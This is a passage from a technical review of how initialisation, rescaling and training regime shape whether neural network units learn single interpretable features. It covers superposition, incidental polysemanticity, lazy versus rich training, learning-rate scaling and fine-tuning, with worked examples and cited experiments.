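Some apparent disagreement between networks is only a difference in numbering, since unit 5 in one network may have the same role as unit 80 in another. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that every unit in an ordinary fully connected layer can implement the same functions, so the architecture does not determine which unit gets which feature. Researchers can correct for this by matching units with similar responses. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites evidence that features in convolutional networks partly match one-to-one across networks trained from different random starts.

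However, the match can be very limited. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a comparison of five separately trained GPT-2 language models in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for being universal. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also found that separately trained networks do not share a common set of neuron directions. Within each network, though, the neurons' directions mattered, and arbitrarily rotated directions could not replace them.

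### More features than units

A network may also have mixed units because it represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition. For example, two linear units can represent three features as directions 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The first unit responds to all three features and the second to two of them. If only one feature is present, projecting the activations onto its direction gives 1, and projecting onto either of the others gives −0.5. A ReLU in the next layer turns the −0.5 into 0, so the network can identify the feature perfectly. If two features are present, projecting onto each of their directions gives only 0.5, so superposition works best when features rarely occur together.

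*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* proposes recovering such features with sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders.

Superposition results from a shortage of units, so a wider layer could in principle give each feature its own unit. A shortage can't explain the redundant codes that van Meegen and Sompolinsky described, because their networks had 500 units for three classes. The networks that Jarvis and colleagues studied also had units to spare, and mixed units appeared in them because they learned faster. Random starting weights can also leave a unit with several features, even when there are plenty of units.

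## Can the random start decide which unit gets which role?

In small networks, the starting weights can determine which unit learns a feature, whether other units share it, and whether one unit learns two unrelated features. These outcomes can differ even between networks that compute the same function before training and are well inside the feature-learning regime.

### Same function, different speeds

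Multiplying a ReLU unit's output weight a by 10 and dividing its input weights w by 10 leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged. But w then changes direction 100 times as fast, because each update to w is 10 times larger and w is 10 times shorter.

In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) uses this rescaling to ask whether units that start with identical features can end up with different roles. (In physics, a gauge is a choice of description that changes nothing observable.) Wang describes each unit by its direction, its coefficient a‖w‖ (the size of its contribution), and its relative scale a² − ‖w‖², which stays constant when training steps are small. For a given error, the coefficient changes at a rate proportional to a² + ‖w‖². If two units have the same coefficient but relative scales of D and −D, their coefficients therefore change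 equally fast, but the unit with the larger output weight changes direction much faster.

A slow unit can still learn if it trains alone. Wang proves that a single student with Gaussian inputs and one ReLU teacher unit ends up matching the teacher whatever its relative scale. For large D, this takes time proportional to 1/D if the relative scale is D, and to D if it is −D. Multiplying D by ten therefore multiplies the ratio of the slower training time to the faster one by 100.

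### Eight identical students

Wang's main example has eight students and one teacher unit, φ(u·x), where u has length 1. Every student starts at 45° to u with a coefficient of 1/8. Each student has one of two scales, with D = 32:

| Student | Output weight a | Length of w | Coefficient | Relative turning speed, a/‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5.66 | 0.022 | 0.125 | 256 |
| Slow | 0.022 | 5.66 | 0.125 | 1/256 |

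If all eight students are fast, they stay identical throughout training. They turn towards the teacher together, and each keeps a coefficient of 1/8. If one student is fast and seven are slow, the fast one aligns with the teacher and its coefficient rises to 1, while the other seven coefficients fall to zero. The two networks compute the same function at the start of training and both compute φ(u·x) at the end, so their outputs at those points can't distinguish them.

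In the network that shares the feature, all eight units pass the alignment test, but removing any one raises the average loss by only 0.004. In the other network, removing the fast unit raises the loss by 0.25, and removing a slow one has no effect.

Activation size would be a misleading measure of each unit's contribution here. The seven slow units lose their output weights but keep input weight vectors of length 5.66, while the fast unit finishes with one of length 0.18. The slow units therefore have activations about 32 times as large as the fast unit's, even though they contribute nothing to the output and the fast unit produces all of it.

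### Why the slow units never catch up

The fast unit's head start keeps the others from ever learning the feature only because all eight units train on the same error. A slow unit would eventually align if it trained alone. But as the fast unit matches the teacher, the error shrinks exponentially, and the force that turns the slow units shrinks with it. The total amount they can still turn is finite and shrinks as 1/D².

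In Wang's simulations with D = 32, the slow units turned by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree after the fast unit had learned the feature, so they stayed at roughly 45° to the teacher. Once another unit fits the target, a unit that points the wrong way only adds error, so gradient descent reduced the slow units' coefficients to zero.

Wang's main theorem covers two or more students that start with equal coefficients and the same direction, up to 60° from the teacher's. One student has a relative scale of D and the rest have −D. If D is large enough, the student with the positive scale learns the teacher's feature and the other students' coefficients tend to zero. Giving the positive scale to a different student makes that student learn the feature instead, without changing the initial function. The proof requires a larger D when there are more students. The theorem holds for continuous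 training, and Wang extends it to gradient descent with small steps.

Both versions use the average loss over all Gaussian inputs, not a finite dataset. In simulations with 512 to 8,192 training examples, the designated student won in all 20 runs at every sample size.

### Two features and unequal starting directions

The theorem assumes only one teacher feature and identical starting directions, which excludes other factors that could compete with the effect of the scales. Wang also ran simulations in ten dimensions with two teacher units and eight student units that started in different directions. Two student units had positive relative scales and the other six had negative relative scales.

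Within the plane of the two teacher directions, students 1 and 4 started about 14° from the nearest teacher direction, and students 2 and 3 started about 32° away. Either pair learned the two features when it was fast, even though 2 and 3 had started farther away. This held for both pairs in all 20 random starts at each of three values of D.

But the starting direction still mattered. When the two fast students, 1 and 2, both began nearer the first teacher, they divided the features between them in only 15 to 17 of the 20 runs. In the remaining runs, slow students kept part of the second feature.

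Wang sets these scales by hand, and an ordinary random start produces smaller differences. If all the input weight vectors have about the same length and the output weights are Gaussian, then for a given error, a unit whose output weight is at the 90th percentile in size starts turning about 13 times as fast as one at the 10th percentile. In the eight-student example, the ratio is 65,536.

Rescaling affects turning speed in more settings than the theorem covers. Wang shows that the effect holds at any moment for ReLU networks of any depth without normalisation layers, with any data and any differentiable loss. However, this doesn't establish which unit will win in a deep network. Weight decay also weakens the effect over time, because it shrinks the relative scale exponentially. If a learning rule treats rescaled versions of a network as equivalent, they compute the same function throughout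 training, so the scales make no difference.

### A race between pathways

Jarvis and colleagues analyse a similar competition in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, using a linear network with two hidden units and one output. Each unit forms a pathway from the input to the output, and the two pathways compete to fit the data. The network specialises if one pathway finishes learning before the other begins. The loss does not favour this outcome, because the network could fit the data equally well with both units contributing.

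The speed of a pathway depends on

k = √(4s² + λ²),

where s is the strength of the relationship between inputs and correct answers, and λ is the pathway's relative scale. (Up to a factor of 2, this is the same rate that Dominé and colleagues found for larger linear networks.) For example, with s = 1, a pathway with λ = 10 has k = 10.2 and one with λ = 0 has k = 2. As the fast pathway learns, it leaves less for the slow one to explain. Once it has accounted for 90% of the relationship, s is effectively 0.1 for the slow pathway, whose k has fallen to 0.2. The time at which the slow pathway would begin to learn keeps moving further away.

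If the slow pathway has λ = 5 instead, k starts at 5.4 and falls only to about 5.0, so that pathway may still learn part of the task. Jarvis and colleagues mapped this trade-off in a phase diagram that shows how close the slow pathway comes to learning for each pair of relative scales. Solutions shift clearly from shared to specialised as the fast pathway's relative scale increases. Increasing the slow pathway's relative scale has the opposite effect.

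The theory assumes that both pathways already point in the right direction, so this race depends on how fast their contributions grow. Wang's fast and slow students adjust their contributions equally fast but change direction at different speeds. The phase diagram also covers only pathways whose output weights are larger than their input weights.

### Specialised ReLU students

Goldt and colleagues found that students with sigmoidal (S-shaped) activation functions specialise and ReLU students do not. Jarvis and colleagues produced the opposite result by choosing the starting weights carefully, with a ReLU student that specialised and a sigmoidal one that did not. They argue that specialisation depends mainly on the starting weights, not the activation function.

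One experiment tested which aspect of the starting weights matters most by training students with two hidden units on a teacher with one. The student's two output weights started at r cos θ and r sin θ. With r = 1, an angle of 0° gives weights of 1 and 0, and 45° gives 0.71 for both. The experiment varied r, θ and the size of the input weights, then measured how evenly the trained student's activity and output weights were spread over its two units.

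The asymmetry between the output weights had the strongest effect, for both ReLU and sigmoidal students, but overall size also mattered. These experiments show that the activation function alone doesn't determine whether units specialise, but we can't infer from a student with two units how much it matters in a wide network. The sparse and redundant codes that van Meegen and Sompolinsky found suggest that the activation function can matter a great deal after long training with weight decay.

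Two solutions that are equally accurate on a first task can lead to different results on a second, depending on whether they leave a unit free. Jarvis and colleagues trained students on a second teacher using elastic weight consolidation, which reduces forgetting by penalising changes to weights that were important for the first task. If the student had specialised, the method could protect the unit in use and leave the spare one free to learn, and errors on both tasks were low for some penalty strengths. If both units shared the first feature, they were equally important, so a strong penalty prevented new learning and a weak one allowed forgetting.

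### Disentanglement and initial gain

Jarvis and colleagues also tested their theory on a β-variational autoencoder. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and reconstructs the image from them. Latents are disentangled if each one tracks a single property of the image, such as an object's colour. The encoder, which does the compressing, had five fully connected layers.

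The experiment scaled the encoder's standard starting weights by a gain g in the first block of layers and by 1/g in the last layer. The gain ranged from 0.3 to 3, with four random starts per setting. As the gain rose, the disentanglement score fell, but reconstruction quality stayed about the same. In one network with a gain of 0.3, changing a single latent changed one property of the image, while in a network with a gain of 2, it changed a mixture of properties.

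The direction of the effect fits the theory, since a small gain makes the later weights larger than the earlier ones. But several layers received the gain g and only one received 1/g, so a smaller gain also made the encoder's initial output smaller. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the balance between layers from the effect of their overall scale. Jarvis and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

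The researchers made a cleaner comparison with a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 latents, trained on the 16 latents of a network that had learned to reproduce handwritten digits. They divided the size of the encoder's starting weights by a number v and multiplied the decoder's by v. Without the usual penalty on activations, larger values of v made the average latent respond to far fewer images, but v made no difference when the penalty was included. The experiment measured how often latents were active, not whether a person could say what they represented.

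### Two features on one unit

The starting weights can also give one unit two roles. Suppose one unit happens to start with the strongest connections to both dogs and aeroplanes. If training amplifies whichever connection is largest, that unit may end up representing both, even though other units are free. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Unlike superposition, it doesn't require a shortage of units.

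A preliminary report on the idea, *Incidental polysemanticity*, studies an autoencoder whose inputs each contain exactly one feature. There are F features and n hidden units, with n ≥ F. The hidden units have no activation function, so their values can be negative, but the output passes through a ReLU. The same weights encode and decode each feature, and a penalty on the activations encourages sparsity.

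Let W_i be the list of weights that connect feature i to the n hidden units. To reproduce feature i perfectly, the network needs W_i to have length 1. If we leave out the interaction between features, each non-zero weight changes in size at a rate proportional to

(1 − ‖W_i‖²) × size − p,

where p is the strength of the penalty. Growth is proportional to the weight's size, but the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. For example, if ‖W_i‖² = 0.9 and p = 0.01, a weight of 0.15 grows at a rate of 0.005 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate. As W_i approaches length 1, the threshold for growth rises, until only one large weight is left.

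If two features have their largest weights on the same unit, whether the unit keeps both depends on the signs of those weights. If the signs match, each feature activates the other's output, and the resulting error pushes at least one of the weights to zero. If the signs are opposite, the unit might have an activation of 1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes. When a dog is present, the aeroplane output would be −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. There is no error to correct, so the unit keeps both features.

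### How many collisions to expect

Any two features have a 1/n chance of starting with their largest weight on the same unit, and a 1/(2n) chance of doing so with opposite signs. There are F(F − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of harmless collisions is

F(F − 1)/(4n), or about F²/(4n).

The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The table gives the expected numbers for three widths. The last column counts each unit once, however many pairs of features collide on it.

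| Hidden units n | Pairs on the same unit | Pairs with opposite signs | F²/(4n) | Units with features of both signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 63.8 | 64 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 31.9 | 15.9 | 16 | 14 |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4 | 3.9 |

The constant of 1/4 is therefore correct for pairs. For units, it is accurate when there are many more units than features, but at a width of 256 it overstates the number of units with two features by about 60%. The figure of 40 is also only a rough prediction, because it leaves out features that a collision displaces to another unit. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports that the number of polysemantic units in trained networks followed the F²/n trend, with a constant fairly close to 1/4.

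Adding width reduces collisions, but a network with 256 features would need more than 16,000 units to bring the expected number of harmless collisions below one. To use fewer units, *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a unit that has two features, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing training. This is meant to leave each copy with one of the features, but the paper doesn't test it.

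The set-up makes collisions unusually harmless, partly because features never occur together. If a dog and an aeroplane appeared together, the unit's activation would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the network would miss both. In a comment on the report, a reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. Hidden ReLU units also can't use opposite signs to separate two features, because their activations are never negative. The network would need another way to tell the features apart, such as their context.

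### Negative starting biases

If the starting weights can produce units with two roles, a different start might prevent them. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* by changing the starting biases. They compressed 512 features, each absent from most inputs, into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection. They then trained a network with one hidden layer, usually of 1,024 ReLU units, to recover the features.

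They presented each feature on its own and divided each unit's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. A unit counted as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999. With ordinary starting biases, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. Higher learning rates produced more of them, and these units tended to have negative biases.

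Jermyn and colleagues then started the biases at around −1. At this value no unit is active on any input, so the gradients are zero and training can't begin. They solved this by applying weight decay to the biases, which slowly moved them towards zero until some units became active. They turned the decay off for the second half of training.

The exact starting value made little difference as long as it was below about −√ε, where ε is the probability that a feature is present. For ε = 1/64, this threshold is −0.125. Below the threshold, 30–50% of the units became monosemantic, which amounts to between 0.6 and 1 monosemantic units per feature. The share dropped quickly above it. The loss was comparable to that of networks with ordinary biases, and slightly lower when there were more units than features.

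A probable reason is that a negative bias filters out weak signals from other features, so the unit responds only when its own feature is present. About 65 units, close to the number of inputs, remained highly polysemantic and had positive biases. Together they provided a rough linear estimate of the features.

The method has limits even in these small networks. When the average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions, hardly any monosemantic units remained. On another task, which required computing the absolute difference between two sets of features, Jermyn and colleagues needed a higher learning rate or slower weight decay in addition to negative biases. The starting bias affects how many units represent a single feature, but not which feature each unit represents.

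### Evidence from larger networks

Most of these results come from small networks and artificial data. Wang's simulations had at most 256 students, and Jermyn and colleagues used only toy tasks. Jarvis and colleagues also used an image autoencoder and two-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, where forgetting followed patterns similar to those in the teacher–student experiments. Kunin and colleagues came closest to testing practical networks with their experiment on the edge-detecting filters of image classifiers, but they did not test which unit acquired which filter.

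*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a later review of the evidence, says that Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism of incidental polysemanticity in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. It also points out that a unit's mixed responses don't reveal their cause. To show that superposition is responsible, researchers would have to recover more features from a layer than it has units.

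Measurements on language models can show that two classes of text share neurons without showing why. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 with the highest activations for each class of text in several datasets. In one dataset, more than 60% of the neurons selected for the two classes of film review were the same. The overlap could come from a shortage of neurons, from the random start or simply from what the two kinds of review have in common.

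## Are the networks people train lazy, and is less laziness always better?

Successful image classifiers and language models generally don't train lazily, although fine-tuning a pretrained language model is often nearly lazy. Making a network less lazy doesn't always improve it. Reducing laziness can delay the start of learning, and fully connected networks often classify images better when they train lazily.

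### Diagnosing the regime

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers set the regime through the output multiplier or the starting weights. For a network that has already been trained, they have to measure the regime, and any of the usual measurements can be misleading.

One way to measure how lazy a network is is to compare its feature kernel or tangent kernel on the same inputs before and after training. Geiger and colleagues divide the size of the change by the size of the initial kernel. Others use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures the similarity of two kernels from 0 to 1 and ignores their overall scale. The tangent kernel often takes too much compute, and the feature kernel of the last hidden layer is then used instead.

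A kernel can also change for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a network on handwritten digits with strong weight decay and a learning rate close to zero. After 200 passes through the data, its accuracy was still about 10%, the level of guessing, but the CKA between its initial and final kernels had fallen from 1 to 0.20. In another experiment, they made training lazier by dividing the labels by 20 instead of 0.2. Test accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but the CKA between the initial and final kernels was similar in both cases (0.05 and 0.07).

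Another option is to count how often ReLU units switch between active and inactive, as Chizat and colleagues did for their image classifiers. This misses any change that doesn't cross zero. In the earlier mean-field example, one training step moved the pre-activations of all 5,000 active units by 1, but only about 1,700 of them switched off. The other 3,300 stayed active, even though about half of their activations more than doubled.

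The most direct way to check whether a network is lazy is to train its linearised version, or solve the equivalent kernel regression, and compare the result with the real network. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two have learned the same function, and a large gap may mean only that the linearised network hasn't finished training, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Chizat and colleagues.

A network that has clearly learned features can still resemble a kernel method after training. Geiger and colleagues used the tangent kernel of a trained network for kernel learning and got essentially the same test error as the network itself. The final kernel had therefore captured most of what the network learned about the task.

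### Separating richness from accuracy

Nam and colleagues propose a score that uses neither the initial kernel nor the accuracy. It relies on a tendency of feature learning to remove everything from the last hidden layer except what the outputs need. A network that sorts images into ten classes then uses only about ten directions in that layer, however many units it has. The score is

1 − CKA(K, K_out),

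where K is the layer's feature kernel and K_out is the kernel of an ideal layer that contains only the directions the outputs use, all equally strong. A score of 0 is the richest possible. In the weight-decay experiment the score rose from 0.59 to 1.0, which correctly indicates that the network learned no features. As the labels shrank, it rose from 0.05 to 0.56.

| Network and data | Condition | Test accuracy | Score |
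|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | True labels | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | All labels shuffled | 9.5% | 0.034 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | All layers trained | 99.1% | 0.043 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | Only the last layer trained | 96.8% | 0.51 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | With batch normalisation | 72.0% | 0.073 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Without batch normalisation | 21.7% | 0.66 |

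By this measure ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, is far from lazy. It scores almost the same when trained on shuffled labels, which leave nothing general to learn, so a rich score doesn't mean the features are useful. VGG-16 looks lazy on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) unless it has batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's pre-activations during training.

The score would overstate a network's laziness if the network had learned useful features that its current outputs didn't need. The score also covers only the last hidden layer and assumes that the classes are about equally common.

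Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, use the geometry of the activations instead. All the images of one class produce a cloud of points in the space of hidden activations. The layer's capacity is the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions that a random projection needs to keep the clouds linearly separable. If ten classes need 20 dimensions before training and 10 afterwards, the capacity rises from 0.5 to 1. It is approximately

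(1 + 1/R²) / D,

where R is the radius of the clouds relative to the size of their centres, and D is their effective dimension. With R = 1 and D = 10, for example, the capacity is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.4.

Two networks can therefore reach a similar capacity in different ways. When Chou and colleagues made two-layer networks less lazy, the radius and the dimension both fell at first, but in the richest networks the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling.

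Measuring capacity also shows how much a network had before training, which measurements of change leave out. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 300 hidden units on tasks from neuroscience, such as making a decision from noisy evidence. The networks started from connection matrices of different rank. Those with a low rank changed more during training and so looked richer, but they had started with less capacity, and all the networks finished with about the same amount.

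Rotating a layer's activations changes neither the capacity nor the score of Nam and colleagues, so neither measure can establish whether a unit has a role.

### Why standard scaling doesn't make practical networks lazy

Most people train networks with the standard parameterisation, which combines He initialisation with a single learning rate for all layers. The earlier infinite-width argument implies that the learning rate must then fall as 1/n, where n is the width, to keep the outputs stable, which should make wide networks lazy. In practice, the best learning rate often falls only as about 1/√n, and the networks still learn features.

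Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, trace the discrepancy to the loss. In the earlier example with n = 10,000, a step with learning rate 1/√n moved the output by about 100.

With squared loss, the error is now about 100, so the next step is about 100 times as large, moves the output by about 10,000, and training diverges. With cross-entropy, the network turns its outputs into probabilities. The gradient for each output is its probability, minus 1 if it is the output for the correct class. The size of this gradient never exceeds 1, however large the outputs become, so the next step is no larger than the first.

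Haas and colleagues call this controlled divergence, because the outputs grow with width while the loss, the gradients and the activations stay bounded. For plain gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to n^(−C), it occurs when C is at least 1/2 but less than 1. The table gives the predicted sizes of the changes, ignoring constants, for a network with several hidden layers and n = 10,000.

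| Learning rate | Change in the outputs | Change in later hidden layers | Change in the first hidden layer | With squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n = 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | Stable |
| n^(−3/4) = 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | Unstable |
| 1/√n = 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | Unstable |

At a learning rate of 1/√n, the later hidden layers learn features at any width, but the first hidden layer, which has only d inputs, stops learning as the network widens. In a wide enough network trained this way, units in later layers could acquire interpretable roles, but first-layer units would have them only by chance.

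Haas and colleagues also tested two rival explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that the weight changes gradually stop pushing in the same direction, so the theory overstates the instability caused by large learning rates. But in transformers, the alignment between weight changes and activations barely depended on width, even after 2,000 batches. The second was that the loss rises at first and training then settles in a region where large steps are safe, but their analysis of a two-layer linear network showed that this cannot raise the stable learning rate above order 1/n.

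The predictions held in fully connected networks up to a width of 16,384 and in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate fell as about 1/√n in both kinds of network. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, the best learning rate for language models fell as roughly 1/√n when their normalisation layers had trainable weights, and closer to 1/n when they did not.

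If this explanation is right, cross-entropy should have a larger advantage over squared loss under standard scaling than under μP, where all layers learn with either loss. Haas and colleagues confirmed this prediction on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They suggest reconsidering squared loss for practical use under μP.

### Agreement between networks of different widths

Under μP, networks behave almost identically above a certain width, as in the experiments described earlier. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, found that this width depends on the task:

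| Data | Training | Width at which loss curves nearly agree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | Four passes | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | One pass | 4,000 |

These widths are realistic, given that GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Wide transformers also had nearly identical attention matrices, which record how strongly each position in a text draws on the others.

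On the harder tasks, the agreement broke down as training went on, with narrower networks falling behind sooner. Variation between random initialisations explains only part of this gap, because averaging the outputs of many narrow networks still performed worse than a single wide one. Training repeatedly on the same data also weakened the agreement. With 200,000 images, test performance converged at the largest widths, but training losses did not.

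*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with different output multipliers. Lazy networks learned nearly the same function as each other. Feature-learning networks also agreed strongly with each other by the end of training, but not with the lazy networks. None of these comparisons matches individual units, so they are compatible with the earlier finding that few neurons matched across separately trained GPT-2 models.

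### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. It can work with only a few dozen examples, which is surprising for a model with 100 million weights or more. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked whether the tangent kernel could explain this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. In their experiments on 14 language tasks, training often followed kernel dynamics when they presented the task as filling in a missing word, which resembles the model's pretraining task.

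Other work supports treating fine-tuning as approximately linear. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) cites results in which kernel regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel performed about as well as fine-tuning on both images and text. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. The bound applies to models that stay close to their pretrained weights, which most fine-tuning methods already encourage. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) points to empirical support for the approximation in pretrained language models.

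A pretrained language model can train lazily without relying on random features, because its tangent kernel already reflects the features it has learned. This does not mean that the model was lazy from the beginning. Yang and Hu's theorem implies that pretraining would bring no benefit in the infinite-width kernel limit, whereas pretrained language models need very little further data.

Near-linear fine-tuning should therefore mostly reuse the roles that units already have. If a unit responds to legal language before fine-tuning and its activations barely change, the same description should fit afterwards. The new behaviour would come from many small changes, so a search for one unit with a new role would probably fail. This is a prediction based on the size of the changes, because comparing kernels doesn't test individual units. It wouldn't apply to fine-tuning that moves a model far from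 its pretrained weights.

### Initialisation scale in transformers

The scale of a transformer's initial random weights can affect what kind of solution it learns. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on problems that combine simpler operations, then tested them on combinations absent from training. Depending on the scale, a transformer either learned the separate operations, which it could recombine, or memorised how to answer whole combinations.

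Zhang and colleagues draw the weights of a layer with d_in inputs with a standard deviation of

d_in^(−g),

and adjust the exponent g, which they call the initialisation rate. With 400 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.05 for g = 0.5 and 0.008 for g = 0.8. The solutions that captured the separate operations were also less complex, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this preference for simplicity is what lets a network learn each operation individually. It resembles the preference for sparse solutions that small starting weights produce in diagonal linear networks.

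Kunin and colleagues found similar evidence in a transformer, where smaller embedding weights sped up generalisation. But both results concern how well the network generalises, and a transformer could learn separate operations and still spread each one across many units.

### Very small multipliers and very small weights

Atanasov and colleagues also tested how far feature learning can go. They divided the output of μP networks by a factor γ, which ranged from 10^-5 to 10^5. For the two-layer network, γ is 1/(nα), so a large γ means a small output multiplier. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, as well as vision transformers, on images, using fresh data at every step.

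With a large γ, the loss stays flat for a long time before it drops. A simple model explains why. Take a chain of L weights that all start at 1 and always stay equal to each other. If w is their common value, the output is

(w^L − 1)/γ,

and the target is 1. The final weight must then be (1 + γ)^(1/L). For L = 5, this is 1.0002 when γ = 0.001 and 3.98 when γ = 1,000. In the second case w has much further to go, and the output, from which the gradient comes, initially changes by only 0.005 for each unit of change in w.

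A larger learning rate helps, but only up to a point. The smallest rate that achieves anything in T steps grows as γ/T, while the largest stable rate grows only as γ^(2/L), because the loss becomes more sharply curved as the weights grow. For L = 5 and T = 1,000, ignoring constants, the range of usable rates closes as follows:

| γ | Smallest useful rate | Largest stable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
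| 1,000 | 1 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 |

Beyond γ = 100,000, no learning rate works unless training lasts longer. With only two layers of weights, the lowest and highest learning rates that work both grow roughly in proportion to γ, so the range between them barely narrows.

Very small starting weights cause a similar delay. In the earlier two-layer example, a unit took a time of 17.3 to grow from length 0.001 to length 1, and starting from 0.000001 would take twice as long. Depth makes the delay much worse because each weight's gradient contains the product of the others. In a chain of L ≥ 3 weights that start at a small size s, the time to escape from near zero is proportional to 1/s^(L−2). With five layers, weights that start ten times smaller take 1,000 times as long.

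Atanasov and colleagues found that the last layer's kernel aligns with the task before the loss falls, so the hidden units are still learning while the loss curve is flat. Given enough training time, networks with large γ usually matched or outperformed those with γ = 1, although the gains levelled off.

### When lazy networks generalise better

Lazy networks sometimes have lower test error than feature-learning networks when training data is limited. Geiger and colleagues compared the two regimes in eight set-ups with 10,000 training images each. Lazy training gave lower test error in five, all with fully connected networks. Feature learning gave lower test error with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and with a fully connected network on handwritten digits reduced to their first ten principal components. The eighth comparison was unclear.

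*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why feature learning can do worse than lazy training. In a feature-learning network with one hidden layer, small starting weights or slight weight decay gather the ReLU units around a limited number of directions, at most about as many as there are training examples. Each direction adds a kink to the network's output. If the correct answer varies smoothly in every direction, a few sharp kinks approximate it less well than the many slightly different units of a lazy network.

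They calculated how fast the test error falls for smooth random functions on a sphere in d dimensions. With N training examples, the error falls as N^(−β), where

β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) for lazy training with the tangent kernel,

β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) for feature learning.

In five dimensions, ten times as much data divides the error by about 316 for lazy training (β = 2.5) and about 56 for feature learning (β = 1.75). For rough functions, the two rates are the same. The derivation isn't a full proof, but simulations agreed with it.

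Images have a similar smoothness, because stretching a picture slightly rarely changes what it shows. Petrini and colleagues deformed images so that pixels moved by about one place on average, then compared the effect on the network's output with that of random noise of the same size. On three image datasets, lazy fully connected networks were consistently less sensitive to the deformations than feature-learning ones.

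The clustering that lets a student's units copy a teacher is therefore a disadvantage on these tasks, because aligning units closely with a few directions can make the network less accurate. In convolutional networks, feature learning instead reduces sensitivity to deformations, and Petrini and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

Their results seem to conflict with those of Atanasov and colleagues, who found little or no penalty for strong feature learning. The results probably differ because Atanasov and colleagues used fresh data at every step, so their networks' units couldn't adapt to a small, fixed set of examples. Large language models are also rarely trained on the same data many times, so the fresh-data result is more relevant to their pretraining.

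More data doesn't help if the training examples contain a misleading shortcut. Nam and colleagues encoded the correct label in the first ten pixels of each training image of a digit, but a random label in those of each test image. When they trained all the layers, the network relied on those pixels and generalised poorly. Training only the last layer made the network rely more on the rest of the image and do better.

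Strong feature learning can also make a network less useful for other tasks. Chou and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear readout to each network's last hidden layer to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. As training became less lazy, accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved at first and then dropped sharply in the least lazy networks. In VGG-11, the clouds of activations for the new classes had spread out, which made them harder to separate.
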